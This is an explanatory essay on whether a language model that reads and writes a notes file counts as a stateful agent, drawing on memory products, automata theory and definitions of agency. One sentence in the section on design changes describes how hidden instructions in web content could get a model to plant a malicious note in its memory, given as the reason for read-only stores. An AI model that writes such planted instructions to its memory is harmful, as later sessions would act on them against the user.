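# Whether a language model that can read and write a file is an agent with persistent state

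## What happens when a language model is given a file to read and write?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. If the text is a question, the continuation is usually an answer, which is how chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work. The program by itself keeps nothing from one use to the next. Since about 2024, developers have been giving such models a place to keep notes, often an ordinary text file, which the model can read and revise the next time someone uses it. People disagree about whether the model and its notes together are an agent with persistent state, which roughly means something that acts and whose past carries over into what it does later. They disagree partly because they use the same words for different parts of the system.

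### The model and the software around it

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The weights stay fixed while people use the model. In each call to the model, software converts the input text into tokens (whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words), the model computes new tokens from them one at a time, and software converts those back into text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's programming assistant Codex, defines the context window as the largest number of tokens the model can use in one call, counting both input and output. Text outside the window can affect the answer only if training has already incorporated it into the weights.

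A language model can only produce text, so ordinary software has to carry out any other action. Engineers call this software the harness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness assembles the text, sends it to the model and inspects the output. The output may be a plain answer or a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names an operation the harness offers, such as reading a file or searching the web, and specifies the details. If it is a tool call, the harness carries out the operation, adds the result to the text so far, and calls the model again with the longer text. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, this repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, and a single user request can take hundreds of calls.

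Each of those calls is independent of the others. The model is stateless, meaning that its output depends only on its present input, apart from random sampling. A chat seems continuous because the harness sends the whole earlier conversation again with every new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers who build on the company's Claude models to do this. The guide also notes that the earlier replies need not have come from Claude. A developer can write a reply and label it as the model's, and the model, which has no record of its own to check the transcript against, can carry on from there.

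Developers don't always have to resend the whole conversation with each request. Anthropic is testing "message threads", which store a conversation on its servers so that developers send only the new messages; a thread expires five minutes after its last request. OpenAI has a comparable option, which Codex leaves switched off, partly to keep every request "fully stateless". When a conversation gets close to the limit of the context window, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that includes an encrypted item the user cannot read. The model therefore doesn't always receive the earlier conversation verbatim, but it has to receive some form of it, because its weights have not changed.

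A session is one run that starts with a fresh context window and ends when the harness discards that window. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes the default: "When a session ends, any state the agent built up is gone."

### A budget on Monday, a purchase on Tuesday

Suppose someone is shopping for a bicycle with the help of an assistant. The assistant's harness gives the model one tool for placing orders and another for keeping files. The file tool works as Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes, including the command names. Monday's session takes three calls to the model.

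1. Into the model go the harness's instructions, which describe the tools and tell the model to look through its stored files before doing anything else, and then the user's message: "I have 400 euros for a bicycle. Don't go over that." Out comes a tool call, `view`, with the path `/memories`. The harness looks there and finds nothing.
2. In goes all of that again, plus the model's own tool call and the empty listing. Out comes a second tool call: `create`, the path `/memories/budget.txt`, and the text "Bicycle budget: 400 euros at most. User set this on Monday." The harness writes that text to a disk.
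3. In goes everything so far, plus the harness's confirmation, "File created successfully at: /memories/budget.txt". Out comes "Understood, I'll stay within 400 euros." There is no tool call in this, so the loop stops. The user leaves and the harness discards the text.

Monday's session leaves the model's weights unchanged. Only one line in a file on disk remains from it. The next session also takes three calls.

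4. In go the same instructions and a new message: "This one costs 450 euros. Please order it." Nothing from Monday is in the window. Out comes `view` with the path `/memories`, and this time the harness returns a listing with `budget.txt` in it.
5. In goes Tuesday's text so far, plus the listing. Out comes `view` with the path `/memories/budget.txt`. The harness returns the file's one line, with a line number in front.
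6. In goes Tuesday's text so far, which now includes the words "400 euros at most". Out comes "I haven't ordered it. You set a limit of 400 euros on Monday and this bicycle is 50 over. Do you want to raise the limit?" The order tool stays unused.

The model only produced requests, and the harness did all of the storing. Anthropic points out that a developer can map `/memories` onto keys in a database instead of a folder, and the text that reaches the model can look the same.

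Nothing forced the model to refuse, either. The line from the file was more text for it to take into account, and a model that skipped the fifth call, or read the line and misjudged it, would have bought the bicycle. A harness could instead block every order above 400 euros in its own code, whether or not the model had seen the note. If somebody had opened the file overnight and changed 400 to 500, the sixth call would have contained 500, and the model would presumably have placed the order, since it had no other source for the figure.

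### Five arrangements for who may write

In the example, the model had every permission over the file. In many working systems it has fewer. Most of them use one of five arrangements. Here, "operator" means whoever deploys the system.

| Arrangement | Who writes the text | Can the model add to it? | Can the model erase from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | The operator | No | No |
| Automatic log | The harness | Only by producing output, which the harness records | No |
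| Summary by another hand | A person or another model | No | No |
| Add-only file | The model | Yes | No |
| Read-write file | The model | Yes | Yes |

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can be given fixed instructions. It loads files named CLAUDE.md into the context window at the start of each session, and according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a company's IT department can install one on every employee's machine that no individual's settings can exclude. If a firm put "no purchases above 400 euros" in that file, Tuesday's session would go much as before, though Monday's session would have contributed nothing to it. Developers who want a stronger guarantee that the model won't change such text can use Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted harness, to attach a folder as `read_only`, and the file system will reject any write.

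Letta, a company whose software runs agents over long periods, provides an automatic log. The model can search the actual messages of past conversations, and Letta's *Archival memory* describes this record as automatic, with no curation by the agent. On Tuesday the model would search for "budget" and find the user's own sentence from Monday. The record also includes the model's own replies, even incorrect ones, and the model has no tool for removing them. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a similar search in Claude's chat app.

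ChatGPT relies heavily on a summary written by a separate background process. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that this process, called "dreaming", has curated memories from users' chat history since April 2025. The version that OpenAI released in June 2026 also produces a memory summary that the user can review and correct. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* relays OpenAI's explanation that the old list of saved notes went stale and could contradict itself, with "I'm training for a marathon" next to "I sprained my ankle". In OpenAI's internal tests, factual recall was 82.8 per cent with the new system, up from 67.9 per cent in 2025. With this system, the model has the 400 euros in memory on Tuesday only if the background process selected them. A note can also outlast its conversation, since OpenAI's help pages warn that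 deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it.

ChatGPT is a mixed case, because it still keeps individually saved memories alongside the summary. Managed Agents offers a clearer case, with a process also called dreaming. A separate run consolidates scattered notes into a new store and leaves the original unchanged, and the developer then points later sessions at the new store. If the developer attaches it as `read_only`, the shopping model reads a summary that it did not help write.

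Letta also documents an add-only store called "archival memory," which gives the model one tool for inserting entries and another for searching them. Developers can correct or delete entries, but the model cannot. Letta's *Best Practices* describes this restriction as an intentional guard against forgetting. If the user raises the budget to 500 euros on Wednesday, the model can add the new budget but cannot remove the old one, so a search on Thursday may return both. GitHub's Copilot Memory comes close to being add-only. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, asking the assistant to forget something only "downvotes" the entry, though a person can permanently delete it in GitHub's settings. GitHub also automatically deletes entries that go unused for 28 days.

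In the example, the model can both read and write the file. Besides `view` and `create`, the memory tool has commands to replace a passage, insert a line, and delete or rename a file. On Wednesday the model could replace 400 with 500 and leave no sign in the file that the limit had ever been lower. Claude Code's automatic notes work similarly, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, load by themselves. The model opens the other note files when it needs them. There may still be a second record that the model can't reach. In Managed Agents, every change to a stored note creates an unalterable copy of that version, which remains after the note is deleted.

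Companies revise these design choices. The programmer Simon Willison, in *9 posts tagged “llm-memory”*, recorded in February 2024 that ChatGPT had a new tool called "bio", which the model used to write down what a user wanted it to remember. The background process came later, whereas Claude's app went roughly the other way. In September 2025 Willison quoted Anthropic on a memory summary it was introducing for business customers, but Anthropic's *How does Claude’s memory work?* now describes a model that saves topics during the chat "rather than summarizing conversations after they end". In Managed Agents, one setting determines whether a store is read-write or read-only. Anthropic advises read-only access for any store the model doesn't need to modify, because hidden instructions in a web page or message could get the model to write a malicious note that later sessions would trust.

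### Where the disagreement comes from

People agree on almost all of the above. They disagree when someone asks what "it" remembers or whether "it" has state, because they use "it" to refer to different things.

Some writers consider only the model. A developer who writes as crowecawcaw, in *Stateless LLMs and memory-mutating agents*, calls a language model a pure function, text in and text out, and calls the sense of history in a chat an illusion created by the surrounding software. On this view, the file changes the function's input but not the function. Others consider the whole system, meaning the model, the harness and the stored files. Letta's *Introduction to Stateful Agents* says that an agent "accumulates state" as it deals with the world, and counts the messages, tool calls and memories in Letta's database as that state. The two descriptions are compatible as engineering. The textbook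 by van Duijn and colleagues accommodates both, with one section headed "LLMs are Memory-less Functions" and another on whether the unit of analysis should be the model, the system or the environment.

The question is harder to answer because writers use "agent" for different things. Bolin uses it for the harness, the ordinary program that calls the model, and such a program can clearly store data on a disk. Van Duijn and colleagues use it for the model and harness together. In *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define their kind of agent as having memory management, among other things, so it has memory by definition.

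"Memory" is used just as broadly. Huang and colleagues apply it to text stored outside the model, but also to the weights and to temporary results inside the model, so by their usage a model without a file already has memory. Claude Code lists CLAUDE.md under "Memory files" even though the user may have written all of it. GitHub describes memory as what "stateless AI" lacks.

The budget was in the file all night, but it was never in the weights and was in the context window only from the sixth call. Someone who asks whether the model remembered the budget on Tuesday could therefore be asking about the weights or the context window.

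## Does a stateless model gain state from a file?

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* treats a language model as a function from a prompt to an answer. With x for all the text that goes in and y for the text that comes out, that is

y = M(x)

If we ignore random sampling, a stateless model always gives the same output for the same input. Monday's conversation can therefore affect Tuesday's answer only if Tuesday's input contains information from it.

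With a notes file, each session has one more input and one more output. Let f be the contents of the file when the session starts and f′ the contents when it ends:

(y, f′) = M(x, f)

The equation covers a whole session, so M now includes the harness's fixed routine for calling the model and carrying out its file commands. In the bicycle example, x is the instructions plus the user's messages, and y is everything the system does in return, including any orders. On Monday f was empty and f′ contained the 400-euro limit. On Tuesday M was the same, but f was Monday's f′, and y was a refusal.

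This is the textbook form of a state machine. Programming notes from Data Driven World contrast a pure function, such as y = M(x), with a state machine, whose output also depends on earlier inputs through a single quantity, the state. A digital design lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) specifies such a machine by two rules, one giving the next state from the current state and the input, the other giving the output. The lecture's example is an electronic combination lock, whose rules never change and whose states represent how much of the combination it has received so far. In the system with a notes file, f is the state and M supplies both rules.

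Crowecawcaw is therefore right that a file changes the function's input and not the function itself, but this doesn't show that the system lacks state. The lock's logic circuit is also a stateless function, and a separate register holds the state and feeds it back in at every step. Engineers who build language-model systems use the same form. *FlowState* (2026) labels the stored repository M with a subscript k at the start of the k-th request and k+1 after it, and the software keeps most of that repository outside the model's context.

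A file that never changes does not add state to a stateless model. Its contents are a constant, so the system is still a pure function with some extra text built in.

### The dependence test

The equation suggests a test that doesn't require looking inside the system. The test compares two pasts that differ only in what happened in an earlier session, with the same later session run after each. If the system's behaviour in the later session can differ, the system has persistent state.

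Suppose that on Monday the user sets a spending limit of 400 euros in one case and 500 euros in another. On Tuesday the user sends the same message in both cases, asking the system to order a bicycle for 450 euros. Without the file tool, Tuesday's input x is identical in both cases, so the output y is too. With the file tool, the file f contains "400" in the first case and "500" in the second, so the system refuses the order in the first case and places it in the second.

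A system with state need not respond differently to every input when its history differs. If the file sets a spending limit of either 400 or 420 euros, the model would refuse a 450-euro bicycle in both cases, but a 410-euro bicycle would exceed only the lower limit. Automata theory treats two histories as leaving a machine in the same state if no later input could make it respond differently. One clear difference in response to the same input is therefore enough to show that a system has state, while one pair of matching responses is only weak evidence that it has none.

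Random sampling complicates the comparison, because two Tuesdays can differ even after the same Monday. The model computes a probability for each possible next token and software draws one, so M gives a distribution over outputs, and the comparison should be between distributions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a file the system orders the bicycle in 90 runs out of 100 whichever limit the user gave on Monday. Individual runs vary, but the limit has made no difference. If, with a file, the system orders the bicycle in 3 runs out of 100 after the lower limit and 90 after the higher one, the limit has made a difference. Fixing the random draws in advance would show this with fewer runs. Chance can also become part of the state. If the model saves the limit on only eight Mondays out of ten, Tuesday's behaviour depends on a draw made the day before.

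The test can mislead if information from Monday reaches Tuesday's session by a route other than the file. A user who types "as I said, 400 at most" on Tuesday has changed x by supplying something from their own memory. Monday's session may also leave traces outside the file. If it ordered a helmet, Tuesday's session could find the order in the shop's records without any notes. By this test, the model and the shop together have persistent state, and whether the shop counts as part of the system depends on how one defines the system. To test the file alone, an experimenter has to put everything else back as it was and swap only the file.

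Of the five arrangements described earlier, only fixed instructions fail the dependence test, and even they pass if the operator rewrites them in response to what happened in earlier sessions. An automatic log passes because the harness's recording rule determines its next contents from its old contents and the session, which is enough for a state machine. Whether such a log is the model's *memory* is a separate question. The test therefore does not identify what is special about letting the model write the file.

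### One bit for a cart

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error from rewards, worked on that problem long before language models. *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) studies a cart on a line of five locations. The cart gets a reward for driving from the unloading point at one end to the loading point at the other and bringing back a load, but it can't sense whether it is loaded.

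The cart starts with a memoryless policy, a rule that picks an action from the current observation alone. Each stop between the two ends looks the same on the way out as on the way back, so a fixed rule must choose the same direction both times. If it always goes right, the cart reaches the loading point but returns there forever, because it goes right again at the first stop on the way back. If it always goes left, the cart never reaches the load. Tossing a fair coin at every intermediate stop would eventually complete the trip, but it would take 32 moves on average instead of the necessary eight.

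Peshkin and colleagues then gave the learner one bit of external memory, with one action to set it to 1 and another to clear it to 0, and made the bit part of what the learner observes. These rules now solve the problem:

| Location | Bit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Unloading point | 0 | Set the bit |
| Unloading point | 1 | Go right |
| In between | 1 | Go right |
| Loading point | 1 | Clear the bit |
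| Loading point | 0 | Go left |
| In between | 0 | Go left |

The policy is still memoryless because each row depends only on what the cart observes at that moment, but its observations include the result of its own earlier action. If the bit starts at 1, the trip takes nine steps, counting the change of the bit as a step. Peshkin and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, with 50 runs of 1,000 trials each. Most runs settled on nine steps, although a few found the best route and then lost it. They compare using the bit to writing a grocery list, or leaving a book by the door as a reminder to take it to work.

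The cart example is the usual starting point for this idea in reinforcement learning, but the idea is older. *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) traces it to Michael Littman, who described a hypothetical learner with external bits in 1993, and credits the 1999 paper with the first experimental results. It also states the general case, in which an external memory consists of a set of possible contents, a set of writing actions, a rule for how the contents change, and a starting condition. Adding such a memory never makes the best memoryless policy worse, because the policy can ignore it. If the memory is large enough, the best memoryless policy does as well as the best policy that uses the entire history. Without external memory, the gap between the two can be arbitrarily large.

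Those statements describe the best policy, which a learner may not find. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested a small world in which a hidden force drags the learner downwards, away from a cookie, until it presses a button. One bit is enough to record whether the force is on, but neither of two standard algorithms learned to use the bit consistently. This is partly because the learner can write anything at any time. If it records "force off" before pressing the button, its next observation looks like one in which the cookie is easy to reach, and it learns the wrong lesson from what follows. A memory that let the learner choose when to save, but only let it save real observations, worked better.

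A file can give a language model state even if its contents are false, because state only requires that earlier events make a difference later. A model that mistakenly wrote "Budget: 4,000 euros" on Monday would pass the dependence test as well as one that wrote the right figure.

*The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026) describes language models trained to edit their own context through a set of memory operations. The best of them scored 52 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long research tasks, while comparable ordinary models scored around 5 per cent.

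### What writing adds to computing power

The cart gained one bit. To work out how much a model could gain from an unlimited file, theorists ask which problems a machine can solve for inputs of any length.

The weakest machine in the standard ranking is the finite state machine, or finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and no other storage. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proves that a language model with a finite context window and no random sampling is equivalent to one. A single call is stateless, but the model writes its answer one token at a time and each new token joins the text in the window, so the window's contents act as state until the session ends. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 4,096 allow about 10^20,480 possible contents. Because this number is finite, the model cannot solve some problems, such as deciding whether a text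 of any length reads the same backwards.

The Turing machine is at the top of the ranking. It has a finite set of states and an endless tape. At each step it reads one cell of the tape, writes a symbol there, and moves one cell left or right. A *universal* Turing machine can run any program stored on its tape, and computer scientists generally agree that this covers every procedure any computer could carry out.

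Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used an existing model as the control unit of a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. A dictionary outside the model stored the contents of each tape cell, the current position, and the prompt for the current state. In each cycle, the harness put the current cell's symbol into that prompt and sent it to the model. The model returned a short line of assignments, which the harness carried out. For instance, in state A with a 0 in the cell, the assignments had to amount to "write 0, move right, go to state B".

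Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state treats both symbols alike, so there were 29 prompts to check. Schuurmans ran all of them on Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B with random sampling switched off, and every answer was correct. Those checks were enough because any computation on this machine, however long, is a sequence of those 29 cases. The model's weights never changed, and Schuurmans kept the harness's own text processing within the limits of a finite automaton so that the extra computational power couldn't have come from the harness.

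That precaution matters because, as Cui, Wei and He (2026) point out in *Position*, a harness that can run Python programs is universal whatever model it contains, even a useless one. They also object to many earlier proofs about transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Those proofs let the context window or the numerical precision grow with the input, so they describe a family of ever larger models rather than a single deployed model. They regard Schuurmans's result as experimental evidence that one model performs the steps, without a construction showing how a transformer does so.

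Cui and colleagues instead hold the model fixed, limit the harness to simple operations, and vary what it does with text that no longer fits in the window:

| What the harness does | Resulting power |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a summary that fits in the window | No more than a finite state machine |
| Removes one token from the front for each token added at the end | A Turing machine whose tape is only as long as the input, up to a constant factor |
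| Lets the model read and write an outside memory | A full Turing machine |

In the middle row, the tape is limited because the text never gets longer. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) removes this limit by allowing up to two new tokens per step. The queue of text can then grow, and the model becomes computationally universal without a separate memory. A file can provide an expandable store, but so can a harness that feeds a long enough stream of the model's output back to it.

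*Neural Paging* (Chen and Liu, 2026) describes a system that stores a Turing machine's tape in an outside memory as numbered blocks. The system fetches the block it needs by number, applies one step of the machine, and writes the block back, so for a fixed block size the work grows only in proportion to the number of steps. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed numerical precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, even if the whole expression fits in its input. Rounding makes its markers for word position repeat over long distances and turns very small attention weights (which set how much each earlier token counts) into zero. The paper also shows how to build, for any Turing machine, transformers that reproduce it when run in a loop with a memory and a few simple tools. One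 transformer can fill both roles in this design, choosing the next step and carrying it out.

Qiao and colleagues also tested the arrangement on real models, using 1,300 arithmetic problems of up to 30 operations each. In one condition, the model answered in a single response. In the other, a harness stored the expression, and in each pass of a loop the model chose and computed an operation and the harness wrote the result back. On 30-operation problems, scores were 18 to 35 percentage points higher with the loop, depending on the model. On short problems they were sometimes lower, because every extra step can introduce an error. With GLM4.5-air, the model they examined most closely, the loop reduced mathematical mistakes from 341 to 126 but increased failures such as badly formatted or cut-off output from 11 to 90.

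### Rereading, and adding without erasing

A result from automata theory helps separate the effect of writing to a file from the effect of rereading it. An ordinary finite automaton reads its input once, from left to right. Rabin and Scott (1959) studied automata that can also move backwards and reread, but never write, and showed that they recognise exactly the same sets of inputs as ordinary ones. Shepherdson gave a shorter proof the same year.

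If the input is split at any point, the rereading machine may return to the left-hand part many times, but that part never changes, so a small table can record all its possible effects on the machine. For each state in which the machine might re-enter that part from the right, the table gives the state in which it will leave, or shows that it never will. One more entry covers the first pass. A machine with n states has at most (n+1)^(n+1) such tables, which is 256 for three states. An ordinary automaton can keep the current table as part of its state and update it with each new symbol, so it never needs to look back.

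Rereading can still greatly reduce the number of states a machine needs, and the theorem covers only machines that accept or reject their input. A machine that produces text can do more if it can reread, such as print its input in reverse. But for a language model, an unchanging handbook of any length can supply only facts, not working space, so the model can store intermediate results only in its context window.

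Unlike a handbook, a log grows, partly from the model's own output. Viriyasuthee analyses this case by treating a system's work as a network of notes, each with a goal and a result. The decision-making function is stateless and receives only the current note and a limited number of its neighbours. If the function can rewrite any note, the system has the full power of a Turing machine.

If rewriting is forbidden, the function may open a sub-task under the current note, finish it, and return to the note above, but it can't revise finished work, and each note can have only a limited number of sub-tasks. Such a system is equivalent to a pushdown automaton, which is a finite state machine with a stack whose top item is the only one it can reach. It can check that brackets match to any depth, but not that a run of a's is followed by equally many b's and then equally many c's. Viriyasuthee puts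 ReAct, a common pattern in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, in this class.

Letting the system look up its old notes restores full power only if the queries carry state of their own. A model with a finite window can compose only finitely many different queries, so they can distinguish only finitely many places in an endless history. In Viriyasuthee's construction, the surrounding software gives each note a label and computes each new label from the previous one. In the proof, the label is a count that goes up by one for every cell to the right on the tape. The software returns the most recent note whose label matches. The labels can grow without limit, and the model never has to fit them into its window.

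Adding a note can have the same effect as overwriting an old one, because a newer note takes precedence over an older one with the same label. The old note stays on record. In the earlier example, the add-only store still holds the 400-euro limit after the user raises it to 500. If a lookup returns only the latest entry under "bicycle budget", the system behaves as if the model had edited the file. Letta's search does not guarantee that only the latest entry is returned.

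So a model can have unlimited working space without being able to erase what it has written, as long as its record grows with its output and it can look up any part of that record. Lookup also affects speed. Viriyasuthee considers a job with N parts in which each part depends on all the earlier ones. The number of steps grows as N² with free rewriting and as N² log N with labelled lookup. Without lookup it grows as 2^N, because the system has to redo earlier parts every time it needs them. For 30 parts, ignoring constant factors, that is 900 steps with free rewriting, about 4,400 with labelled lookup, and about a billion without lookup.

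### Finite files and failed lookups

Real files are finite, so on a strict reading of the theorems, every actual system would be a finite state machine. The 25 kilobytes that Claude Code loads from its index of notes can take about 10^60,000 different forms, a large but finite number. The same objection applies to laptops, but programmers still find it useful to treat them as universal computers. In any case, a system doesn't need unlimited memory to have persistent state, since one bit was enough for the cart.

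Lookup is a more practical worry. The construction by Chen and Liu needs exact retrieval by address, and they note that many memory products instead search approximately, by meaning. By their bound, if a retriever includes the right block in its results 99 per cent of the time, a task with 1,000 requests will have at most ten extra misses on average. Even one miss can lead the model to buy the wrong bicycle, because if the search misses the budget note, the limit is still in f but has no effect on y.

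The model also has to carry out each step correctly. Schuurmans called Flan-U-PaLM's behaviour "brittle". Other models failed the same test, and prompts with an if-then-else structure never worked reliably. Models have improved a lot since then, but even a low error rate makes long computations unreliable. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, with independent errors and no correction, a run of 1,000 steps is correct only 37 per cent of the time.

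A machine can be universal without having goals. It runs whatever program is on its tape, whether that program plays chess or adds up a payroll. According to Cui and colleagues, Turing-completeness concerns only whether a function is computable under some encoding, not whether a model can learn the solution or use it robustly. Having state implies even less, since a combination lock has state. A shopping assistant with a notes file has state too, but whether it is also an agent depends on what one requires of agents.

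## By which definitions of an agent does the system qualify?

A system can have state without being an agent. A combination lock does, and so does a script that reads a number from a file, adds one, writes the result back and stops. If the script runs on Monday, the number it writes on Tuesday is one higher than it would otherwise have been, so it passes the dependence test, though hardly anyone would call it an agent.

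There are also agents without state, at least in textbooks. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence describes a "simple reflex agent", which chooses each action from what it senses at that moment and nothing else. Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, a textbook chapter, calls this a purely reactive agent and writes it as a function

action: S → A

where S is the set of situations the environment can be in and A is the set of available actions. The chapter's example is a thermostat, which turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off otherwise. An agent that uses its past is a function from whole sequences of situations to actions. Wooldridge also describes agents that update an internal state at each step, and notes that they can't do anything that a function of the full sequence couldn't do.

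So having state is not enough to make something an agent, and some definitions don't require it. Wooldridge reports that the field has never agreed on a definition. The shopping assistant qualifies under some of the main definitions but not others, and the file affects the result under only some of them.

### Sensing and acting over time

*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) compares ten definitions then in use. Russell and Norvig's was among the broadest, covering anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it. Franklin and Graesser objected that if input counts as sensing and output as acting, every program is an agent. Their own stricter definition requires an autonomous agent to be part of an environment, sense it and act on it over time, pursue its own agenda, and act so as to affect what it senses later. A designer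 can build in the agenda.

They test this on a payroll program, which fails because its output doesn't normally affect its later input and because it "runs once and then goes into a coma, waiting to be called again". A spell checker that someone starts from a menu fails for the same reasons, but one that watches a person type and corrects as they go might pass.

A single model call is like the payroll program. The loop is more like the second spell checker, even without a notes file. For example, if the assistant orders a helmet, the shop's order page will have changed the next time the model requests it. The loop also continues until the model produces output with no tool call. This is close to Franklin and Graesser's remark that a software agent typically runs until it decides not to.

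With a read-write file, what the assistant does on Monday affects what it reads on Tuesday. Overnight, though, the assistant is like the payroll program: it stops running until it is called again. If that disqualifies it as an agent, the file doesn't help, because text on a disk can't start the assistant running, whereas a timer in the harness could.

The counter script's output, by contrast, does affect its later input, but each run lasts only an instant. If a programmer put the script in an endless loop, the only remaining objection would be that it has no agenda. Franklin and Graesser accept built-in agendas, so they would probably have to count it as an agent.

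Wooldridge adapted his definition from one he published with Nicholas Jennings in 1995, which listed four properties: autonomy, social ability, reactivity (responding in time to changes) and pro-activeness (taking the initiative towards a goal). In the later chapter, Wooldridge requires only that an agent act autonomously in some environment to meet its design objectives, and he reserves the other three properties for *intelligent* agents. Autonomy here means acting without intervention from people or other systems, with control over one's own internal state and behaviour.

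That definition excludes MYCIN, an early AI program that advised doctors on blood infections, because it got its facts from a user and gave its advice to a user, without dealing with an environment directly. A single model call that answers a question is excluded for the same reason, but a loop with an order tool is not.

The assistant has more control over its internal state with a read-write file than with a read-only record, because it can revise the file. This does not change whether it meets the definition, since ordinary software objects (bundles of data and procedures) also control their own state. Objects lack control over their behaviour because they run a procedure whenever another part of the program calls it, as the counter script does. The assistant showed the sort of control Wooldridge has in mind on Tuesday, when it received a request to order a bicycle and did not carry it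 out. The note was the reason for that refusal, but an assistant without notes could refuse for some other reason, such as the shop looking fraudulent.

### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions had different effects. The definition is based on the idea that an agent chooses its actions for the effects they will have.

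"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. Ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 if it heads left. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will head left. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent under this definition, even if it blocks the pipe well.

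A thermostat also fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with its design process* as an agent. They say the same about a program trained by trial and error and then frozen, because the training process adapts but the frozen policy generally doesn't.

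A language model's weights are frozen in this sense. Suppose the shop changes its website so that the order tool now places a bid in an auction. Without a file, the assistant may discover this on Monday and work around it for the rest of the session, but it will make the same mistake on Tuesday. With a read-write file, it can leave the note "order tool only places bids, use checkout instead" on Monday and get the order right from the start on Tuesday. In Kenton and colleagues' account of repeated trials, the mouse adapts by learning from earlier rounds. If a session is a round, the file lets the assistant adapt in the same way, so adding one can change whether the system qualifies as an agent.

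A read-only record might serve the same purpose as a writable one. An automatic log would contain Monday's surprise. A handbook would stay wrong until the operator revised it. What adapted would then be the assistant plus the operator, much like the thermostat plus its designers. The counter script would keep adding one regardless of the effect.

The case is less clear when a model is simply told in its prompt that the consequences of its actions have changed. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because one can tell a human this in ordinary language. One can tell a model too, and even a single call may then produce a different action, but it is unclear whether that action reflects a new policy or the old policy with a new input.

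*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) finds a problem of this kind in the formal definition. Kenton and colleagues divide a causal model into ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, and "mechanism" variables, which set how the ordinary ones depend on each other, but they don't define what makes something a mechanism. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* points out that essentially the same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and that the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included.

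Whether the notes file makes the assistant an agent by this definition depends on a choice of notation. In the equation y = M(x, f), the file f is one more input to a rule M that never changes, so nothing has adapted. The same assistant can be described by y = M_f(x), where f determines which rule is in force, and then the rule adapts every time the file changes. The file affects what happens on Tuesday under either description. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids the choice by building its measure on ordinary causal models.

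Kenton and colleagues offer their definition as an alternative to, or an elaboration of, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". As they summarise that view, an agent is something whose behaviour one can usefully understand as trying to achieve an objective. This is a matter of degree. "It thinks the limit is 400 euros and is trying to keep to it" lets one predict Tuesday's refusal well without knowing anything about tokens. Such descriptions are equally useful for an assistant without a file during a single session, but it would be wrong to expect that assistant to act on Monday's conversation. The file therefore changes which beliefs are worth attributing and for how long. The stance can also be useful for a single call, for instance when the model is choosing a chess move. It adds nothing for the counter script, because "it wants the number to go up" predicts no more than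 "it adds one".

### Tools in a loop, and Foster's four properties

Engineers who build these systems often define an agent as a model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal. This definition excludes the single call, which has no loop, and the counter script, which has no model. The other three cases qualify, since a notes file counts as a tool.

The computer scientist Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, asks for more. Agentic systems, on this account, are persistent, autonomous and goal-directed, and they operate in open environments, where nobody has given them a complete model of what their tools do. Foster then defines an agent by four components:

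- G, a goal, which may be vague or change over time
- Π, a policy generator, which works out courses of action while the system runs
- M, memory, which here means accumulated state that persists across interactions (and not the model, as in the equations above)
- E, an interface to the environment, made up of possible actions and observations

Requiring a policy generator excludes much existing software. A Kubernetes operator, for example, watches a group of computers and corrects any departure from a specified condition. It runs for months without help and has a goal of sorts, but developers fixed its responses in advance. Foster places systems on a scale from fixed procedures, through planning programs, to systems that generate policies freely. The counter script is at the fixed end. The Remote Agent, which planned a spacecraft's activities in the 1990s, was well along the scale, but like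 other classical planners it needed engineers to describe beforehand what each action would do. A language model often has to work that out as it goes.

The model by itself doesn't qualify, because Foster says a stateless language model lacks memory (M) and doesn't pursue goals from one interaction to the next. A loop without a file has working state during a session, but Foster lists that separately from memory, so the loop has G, Π and E but lacks M. A read-write file supplies M. This is the clearest case of a file changing whether the system qualifies, though it does so because the definition requires persistence. That requirement is not an argument against the view that something could be an agent for one afternoon. Among read-only records, an automatic log could serve as M because it accumulates, but a fixed handbook could not.

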